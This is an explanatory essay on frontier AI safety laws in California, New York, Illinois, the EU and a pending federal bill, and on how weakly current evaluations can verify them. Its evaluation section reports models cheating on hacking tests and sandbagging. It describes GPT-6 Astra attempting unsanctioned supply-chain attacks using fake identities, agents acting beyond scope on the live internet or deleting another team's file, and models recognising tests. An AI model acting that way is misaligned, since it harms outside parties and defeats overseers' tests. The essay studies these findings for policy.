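# Writing AI safety obligations before the measurement science to verify them exists

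## What is a safety duty, and what would verify it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for users. Since 2024, legislatures have begun to place safety duties on the companies that build them, starting with the European Union's AI Act. California followed in September 2025 with the first such law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and a national bill reached the House of Representatives in July 2026. The American texts address a short list of hazards: models that help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carry out an attack without human direction, or escape their developer's control. Law often deals with a hazard by measuring it,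 as food law does with bacteria counts. For frontier models, the main instrument is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, but evaluations are still unreliable for some of these dangers and missing for others. Legislators are therefore writing duties before the means exist to verify them, that is, to show an outsider that a developer has met them.

In its simplest form, a safety duty forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass casualties. Few people would object to that, but to show an inspector that it has complied, the developer would need to know how likely the model is to contribute to a mass-casualty event. In the case of deliberate misuse, that likelihood is the product of the probabilities that somebody with harmful intent gets access, that the safeguards fail to stop them, that the model gives help they could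 not have found elsewhere, and that the attempt then succeeds. An evaluation can provide some evidence about the safeguards and the help, but a clean result is weak evidence because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. The other two probabilities depend on people outside the laboratory, and there is no series of past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Even if the developer arrived at a figure, say one in 10,000 a year, the duty sets no threshold to compare it with. An inspector could not prove a breach either, short of a disaster or a very alarming test result.

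### The parts of a legal duty

A legal duty has six parts: who it binds, what triggers it, what conduct or result it requires, what evidence counts as proof, when it takes effect, and what the consequences of a breach are. Some of these parts depend on measurement much more than others.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An accountant and an engineer can determine whether a company meets this definition.

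Triggers vary more in how easy they are to recognise. The release of a new frontier model is a public event, but a "critical safety incident" may be much harder to recognise. The term covers the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer cannot recognise without the measurement that is missing.

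SB 53 mostly requires documentation. A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, and the framework must describe them.

Proof is the weakest part of a safety duty, because anyone can check that a company has a framework but few outsiders can check that the company follows it. SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but requires no outside audit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.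 Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

A duty usually starts on a fixed calendar date. Its start depends on measurement when a legislature ties it to an event, such as the publication of a technical standard or the arrival of competent assessors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the pending federal bill, does this for one of its duties. The largest developers must hire a licensed outside assessor within a year of the first such licence being issued or within 90 days of first reaching that size, whichever is later. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence.

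The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident or departs from its own framework. The Illinois act also covers failure to obtain the audit, but neither act lists releasing a dangerous model as grounds for a penalty.

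### Outcomes and processes, principles and rules

The opening example is an outcome duty, which requires the developer to achieve a result, whatever steps it takes. The duty to publish a framework is a process duty, which requires particular steps regardless of the outcome. A court can check compliance with most process duties using documents and dates, which makes them attractive when nobody can measure the outcome. But a company can comply by writing a poor plan and following it exactly.

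American states chose process duties partly because a stricter alternative had failed. California's legislature passed that alternative, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 is an attempt to put those recommendations into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also defends the choice on principle, arguing in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

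The federal bill comes closest to an outcome duty. Its standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model is almost certain to bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100. If the benefits are half as large, the threshold falls to 1 in 200. No existing evaluation can estimate the probability of catastrophe nearly that precisely, and the estimate of benefits may be no more precise.

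Perhaps for this reason, the U.S. House of Representatives bill does not fine a developer whose model falls short of the yardstick. The fines in its assessment section are for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or not responding to its reports. The yardstick affects assessors more directly, since they can lose their licences if models they verified fall short and they had not raised the problem. The bill leaves the rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory to later regulations.

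Duties also differ in how much they settle in advance. A rule has fixed content. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. A principle, such as "take reasonable care", gets its content later from regulators, courts or professional practice. (Legal theorists often call this a "standard", which can be confused with a technical standard.) Both process and outcome duties can take either form. "Report within 72 hours" is a process rule, and "assess risks adequately" is a process principle. An outcome duty could be a rule that sets a numerical limit or a principle that bans unreasonable risk.

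Principles are easy to write without measurements, but the lack of measurements also makes them hard to comply with. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law with a memorandum criticizing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement follows California's model. Both states mention "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk, but they do so in the legislative findings, which are not binding.

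### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides on a release can err by approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 models come up for release and 10 of them are dangerous. An evaluation flags 8 of the dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so 2 dangerous models are released and 19 safe ones are blocked. A stricter pass mark might catch 9 of the dangerous models but block 57 safe ones. Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better evaluation. A regulator of frontier models is in a worse position than this example suggests, because nobody can tell afterwards which of the 200 models were dangerous, so nobody knows the error rates.

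Allowing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one also have different consequences. A dangerous model may do enormous harm, and no one can recall it if its developer has published the weights. Blocking a safe model deprives people of the medicines, software and research they would have had from it. That loss is harder to see, and it happens again with every mistaken refusal.

Process duties mostly avoid blocking safe releases. SB 53 blocks a release only where the developer's own framework commits it to hold back. But this means the state accepts whatever rate of dangerous releases results from developers' own judgement.

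When the evidence can't show whether a model is safe, the burden of proof determines whether the law risks blocking safe models or allowing dangerous ones. A licensing scheme that puts the burden on the developer blocks the doubtful cases. The federal bill puts it on the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would have to show adequate evidence for the order at a hearing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. The drafters evidently considered the state of the science, because the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had published methods for making one.

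### The laws and where they stand

Five instruments recur in the debate over these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share one template. Much of the federal bill's language also comes from that template.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Start dates | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers over them from 2 August 2026; later, postponed dates for high-risk systems | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
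| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law | Framework and compliance audit one year after enactment; outside assessment of adequacy one year after the first assessor's licence | Above 10²⁶ operations; "large" and "very large" developers by revenue and AI spending |

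Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act twice. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the original in June 2025, and an amendment she had negotiated became law the following March. The amendment repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one. Some summaries still give figures that are not in the amended text. Levi and colleagues, for instance, list a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs.

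The FRONTIER Act is the least settled of the five. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader discussion draft, which the sponsors reworked over seven weeks of comments (press release carried by Capitol Releases). In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published revisions in November, so the details of the July text used here may change. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing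 laws that impose new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and who counts as a developer

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

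- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that is publicly accessible elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government. The federal bill keeps the numbers, adds cyber weapons to the list, and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available".

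The numbers in this definition describe the size of a harm. An official can count casualties after an incident, but before one must judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and no state attaches a probability to those words. Small harms that add up over many incidents fall outside the definition. Drafters can reduce the dependence on measurement, for example in incident reporting. The states count a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops that condition, so a theft is reportable once the developer has good reason to believe it happened, and nobody needs to estimate what might follow.

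Since legislators cannot sort developers by the danger of their models, they sort them by computing power and revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the figure of 10²⁶ operations was already in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A developer can calculate the number of operations from its own records before release, and its revenue is in its accounts, but neither figure measures danger. The count covers training and later fine-tuning but leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, which can also raise its performance. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

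A developer's duties also depend on the choice of financial threshold. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on developing models falls below the revenue threshold in the state laws, so it needs no framework. Under the federal bill it is a "large" developer, because that category starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only "very large" developers must hire a licensed assessor, and that category starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

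Europe treats its threshold as a presumption. A provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The federal bill is more rigid. It requires the responsible official to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking gains in algorithmic efficiency into account, but it allows the official only to raise them. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower a threshold, but the official would have to go back to Congress to do that.

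Thresholds determine whom a duty binds. Drafters have five main ways to write the rest of the duty when nobody can yet measure the danger. They can let the duty start only when a technical standard, or some other means of verifying it, is ready. They can state a broad principle and leave regulators and courts to fill it in. They can require a safety plan and have outsiders audit it. They can offer a safe harbour, which protects developers that follow an approved practice from some or all liability. Or they can add a sunset clause, which ends the duty on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

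## What can tests of AI models prove today?

All five methods eventually require someone to test a model and draw a legal conclusion from the result. Suppose a regulator wants to establish that a model can help criminals break into company networks, and has a report that the model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises. The score supports the finding only if the exercises resemble real break-ins (validity) and the testers brought out everything the model could do (elicitation). Another team should get a similar score (reliability), and the model has to behave in real use as it did in the test (transfer).

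The hacking exercises are a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Many of the best public results for both kinds of evaluation come from cybersecurity, because a computer can check whether a model broke into a practice machine. Nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen.

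### Does the test measure the hazard?

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but practising law is different from passing the exam, as Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026). Hacking tests have a similar weakness. Testers usually hide a "flag", a short string of text, on a practice machine, and a model passes if it submits the flag. The score measures hacking ability only if the model found the flag by hacking.

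*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. Counting only the passes without cheating, the average success rate was 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

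The experimenters then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version warned them that cheating meant automatic failure. A measure of the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still produced passes by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions.

The model in the regulator's report may therefore be worse at hacking than its 60% score suggests. Finding a way into the test system's files takes some skill, but not the skill the score is supposed to measure. Only an audit of the transcripts reveals the difference, and audit results vary too. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit that found cheating in just 3.4% of successful runs.

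Government testers have also found models trying to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the science ministry, ran five models 475 times each on its own hacking tasks. Their rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI found that, when asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

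For biological and chemical weapons, testers have to rely on indirect measures of the hazard. The security company Gray Swan, for instance, measures how often an attack on a model's safeguards extracts help with such a weapon. Its public record of results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra extracted help with biological weapons in 2.9% of attempts. That is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon, and the legal definitions of catastrophic risk depend on that.

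### Did the testers bring out the model's full ability?

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% across ten long hacking scenarios but succeeded at least once in nine of them. A tester who ran each scenario once would have expected about six successes, but nine is the better guide when a single success is enough to cause harm.

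Test results also depend on computing power. Most evaluations cap how much an agent (a model working on its own through many steps) may use on a task. AISI has shown that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A criminal group or a foreign government would not be bound by the testers' cap.

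Results also depend on who attacks the model. In its November 2026 competition, Gray Swan paid members of the public to break models' safeguards. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. Some of the rest probably gave up early. But a regulator who had hired one participant at random would most likely have received a report of no breaks, even though other participants broke the models thousands of times.

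The rate per attempt can mislead in a similar way. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attackers may do better, since they learn from their failures, or worse, if the company notices and closes their accounts.

Finally, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Forkast describes a sandbagging test by the evaluation group Apollo in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy failed. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but regulators can hardly rely on models continuing to guess wrong.

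### Does the result repeat?

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes one of the most detailed alignment evaluations a government has published. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target uses. The AISI researchers wanted to know how often a model would try one without permission.

Researchers used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, GPT-6 Astra faced a difficult hacking exercise with a list of networks it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and people it dealt with, so no real systems or people were at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns.

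In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities or sent harmless contributions first to win the maintainer's trust. Other runs ended with the model stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

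These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra delivered the code in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, the count fell to 4 of 49, or 8%. The 29%, 52% and 8% figures all come from the same model in the same month, so a legal limit of, say, 10% would be meaningless unless it also specified the scenarios and the wording of the instructions.

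OpenAI's own alignment evaluations produced a different ranking, indicating that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's conclusion covers restrictions in general, while AISI looked for one kind of violation in scenarios likely to provoke it. But a developer required to show that each new model is at least as safe as the last would pass on OpenAI's evidence and fail on AISI's.

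Gray Swan runs a third, broader set of tests, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its December 2026 results, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model in AISI's study, and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

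Gaps this wide are unlikely to be chance, so the test can distinguish safer models from less safe ones on these tasks. But a low rate, such as 0.8% on 25 scenarios, does not predict the rate on a scenario that Gray Swan did not think of.

### How much do clean runs prove?

The dangers in the state laws are rare events, so the usual evidence of safety will be a long series of runs without a failure. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

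| Clean, independent runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A model that completes a thousand test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day if it carried out 10 million tasks a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure. At $10 a run, that would cost $30 million for one kind of failure in one version of the model.

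Real runs are also not independent. AISI learned this in July 2026, when agents in a hacking evaluation at its laboratory targeted systems on the live internet. It examined 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Dividing 19 by 122 to get a failure rate of about 16% would be misleading, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and AISI treats them as a few connected behaviours. Clustered failures also leave long stretches without failures, which make a model look safer than it is.

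Repeating the same scenario has a similar effect, because a model that behaves well in it once will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 1,000 clean runs, made up of 200 scenarios run five times each, a correlation of 0.5 gives a divisor of 3. That leaves the equivalent of about 333 independent runs and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to roughly 0.9%. If runs of the same scenario always agree, the total is equivalent to only 200 independent runs and the bound is 1.5%.

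Corrections of this kind don't help with situations that the scenarios leave out. The formula applies to randomly drawn tasks like those in the test, but attackers look for inputs that work.

### Does the behaviour carry over from test to use?

AISI deliberately tests something different from the product that the public uses. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking, to see what the model would attempt "with no interventions". AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment with safeguards on. This is a sensible way to find out what would happen if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights. But the results probably overstate the danger of the public product, and nobody can say by how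 much without also measuring the safeguards.

The July incident allows a rough, unplanned comparison between simulation and reality. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35 of the 122 runs, and AISI found out-of-scope actions by that model in one of those 35, or about 3%. In the later simulations, the same model tried to deliver malicious code in 6% of runs. The comparison is only rough because, with one case in 35, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, and because the simulations counted only the most serious behaviour, in scenarios built to provoke it. A proper check would compare the same models on matched tasks in the laboratory and in ordinary use.

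Few institutions collect the data needed to check pre-release test results against how models perform in use. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in March 2026 that monitoring after release lags well behind testing before it, and that the field still lacks validated methods and even common terms. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) discusses this finding and concludes that there is little empirical basis for knowing whether pre-release tests remain accurate once models are in use.

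Transfer from tests to real use is especially doubtful because models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a simulated test may make a model behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave the artificial setting as a reason for attacking, but they could not tell whether this was the real cause or an excuse. The model also declared one string fake because it was supposedly 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64. In several runs, the model attacked a target that it had earlier described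 as probably real.

Anthropic's September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can still do real damage when it is mistaken. A regulator cannot simply assume that test results are too optimistic, or too pessimistic, and correct for it.

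### Why is absence harder to prove than presence?

A capability evaluation can show convincingly that a model is able to do something dangerous. If GPT-6 Astra carries out a long simulated attack from start to finish, it has that ability, at least against targets of that kind. An inspector can read the transcript to rule out cheating, and can repeat the run. The model's failures on other occasions don't matter much.

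A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, stopped too early, or given it poor tools. To show that the model lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out all these other explanations and allow for improvements that users make after release. In practice, they can say only that a competent team with a stated budget tried to get the model to do the task and failed. This is useful to know, especially when the model fails every part of the task by a wide margin, but wide margins become rarer as models improve. On Irregular's easier network attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, so those exercises no longer separate the models well.

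Alignment evaluations are weaker still, because they try to establish how a model tends to behave. A model that has shown an ability once will generally still have it in the next test, but its tendencies can change with the circumstances, as the extra sentence in AISI's study showed. Even a bad result is therefore open to dispute about what it means for other situations. A good result is weaker evidence, since a model with a harmful tendency might recognise the test and avoid showing it.

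Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal what a count of completed attacks cannot. Souly and colleagues had access to all of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and saw that it often considered whether a target was within the rules and sometimes attacked after deciding that it was not. In the ten most provocative scenarios, the model asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It received only an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. But the researchers found that their automated tools sometimes missed statements in which the model identified its surroundings as simulated, because the model reasoned in a different style from earlier models.

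OpenAI accepts the general point. In September 2026 it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the model's release, to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If a law required developers to certify that a model is aligned, OpenAI could not honestly do so on this evidence. Better statistics cannot determine who should bear the burden of uncertainty in such cases, because that is a policy question.

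### Who designs the tests?

Some critics think AI tests have a more basic problem than small samples and artificial scenarios. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, Gasser and co-authors argue that AI measurement is part of the industry it measures and is subject to the same competitive pressures. Developers know which benchmarks matter to customers and regulators, and optimise for them. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. Gasser and co-authors add that nobody needs to plan the deception with AI, because a model can learn in training to do well on tests without becoming safer.

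The claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way goes too far, because testing a model does not normally alter its parameters. The adaptation happens later, when developers train the next version on similar tasks, or earlier, when test questions get into the training data. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data. The broader claim about adaptation still holds, because a regulator who relies on a well-known test for several years will partly be measuring how well developers have prepared for it.

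Abdu and Jacobs are more concerned with authority. The companies that build and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, then use the results as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. In policy debates, evaluations are now used in place of technical standards. A technical standard normally comes from a consensus of experts in the field, often reached through a recognised body, while an evaluation may not have gone through any such process. When a legislature refers to "passing safety evaluations", it may be letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that would otherwise belong to regulators or to experts in public health or consumer protection.

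Even government testing is not fully independent of the AI industry. AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra depended on OpenAI for access to the model and its reasoning. The simulation ran on an internal version of Petri, a testing tool that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had published in 2025, and mostly used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the outside world. AISI's researchers designed the scenarios and checked the grading themselves, and there is no sign that relying on these companies distorted the result. But few other organisations could have supplied what the researchers needed.

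These tests keep finding faults that the companies would prefer not to have, which is the best reply to the critics. AISI published a result that contradicted OpenAI's own ranking of its models. Kouremetis showed that a widely used kind of hacking test had been giving inflated scores. Gasser and co-authors call measurement unstable but do not claim it is useless. They recommend that oversight bodies use several evaluators with different incentives and regularly check whether each test still measures what it was meant to measure. One warning sign they list is that all the leading models suddenly score alike on a test.

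The criticism has more force against clean results than against alarming ones. A company has an incentive to design a test that its model will pass, and little reason to invent a failure. A regulator can therefore give considerable weight to a fault that appears in a developer's own evaluation, and should want outside confirmation when the same developer finds nothing. (A competitor's test calls for the opposite caution.)

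### What can an outsider verify now?

How much an outsider can verify depends on the duty. Duties to file reports or meet deadlines leave records that an outsider can check. A duty to secure a model's weights can be only partly verified, because an inspector can examine the defenses and hire people to try to breach them, but cannot prove that no one has broken in undetected.

| Subject of the duty | Verifiable today? | What an outsider can establish | What remains unknown |
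|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, for incidents that somebody has noticed | Whether the developer sent a report, when, and whether it matches the developer's records | Incidents that nobody detected |
| Weight security | In part | Whether specified controls exist and withstand a trial attack | Whether they would stop a more capable attacker, and whether a theft has already happened |
| Specific capabilities | Yes, if the capability is present; only in part if it seems to be absent | That a model completed a given task, with a transcript to rule out cheating | What the model could do with better prompts, more computing power or later improvements |
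| Rare behaviour | In part, down to rates of about 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand varied runs | An upper bound on the failure rate for tasks like those in the test | Rates near one in a million, and situations outside the test |
| Alignment | Not yet | That a model misbehaved in a particular setting | That it will behave well in settings nobody has tested, or when it believes nobody is watching |

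## Should the law wait for better tests?

Some people think binding safety duties should wait because today's tests are weak. Others want the duties now because they expect developers to produce little of the missing evidence until the law requires it. California's politicians had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 combined process duties with an outcome duty. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a committee paper for California's legislature, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and install reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the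 Board of Frontier Models.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, while developers of large models faced strict requirements for even the most basic uses. He wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was then developing.

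Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped craft it, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He and Newsom were partly talking about different evidence. Wiener had evidence that the risks were real and growing, which Newsom did not dispute, but there was little evidence that the bill's requirements would apply to the dangerous models, which was what Newsom wanted.

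A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power. The duties had changed more than the threshold, since SB 53 does not ban unreasonable risk. Newsom apparently found a crude threshold acceptable when the duties were light.

### The case for waiting

A bad rule is hard to remove because companies hire staff to comply with it and auditors build businesses on it, which gives both a reason to defend it. Meanwhile, the technology keeps changing. If a statute had named one of Irregular's easier hacking exercises as its test, that test would already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra succeeds at them every time.

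Compliance also takes up the time of safety researchers, who are scarce. If a company with 50 safety researchers assigns 10 of them to a required but uninformative test, it loses a fifth of its capacity for safety research. The company may even become less safe while its compliance record improves.

Courts would have trouble too. Under SB 1047, a judge might have had to decide whether a model's risk was unreasonable after one expert put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. With no accepted method for choosing between them, the outcome would have depended on which expert was more persuasive, and developers could not have predicted it when deciding whether to release the model.

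Several researchers and lawmakers have asked for evidence before regulation. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom recruited to help with the next attempt, said on the day of the veto that effective governance must depend on scientific evidence, Courthouse News reported. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors were more qualified in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for lighter measures.

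### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting because the existing evidence is biased, and more of the same will not settle the question. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect.

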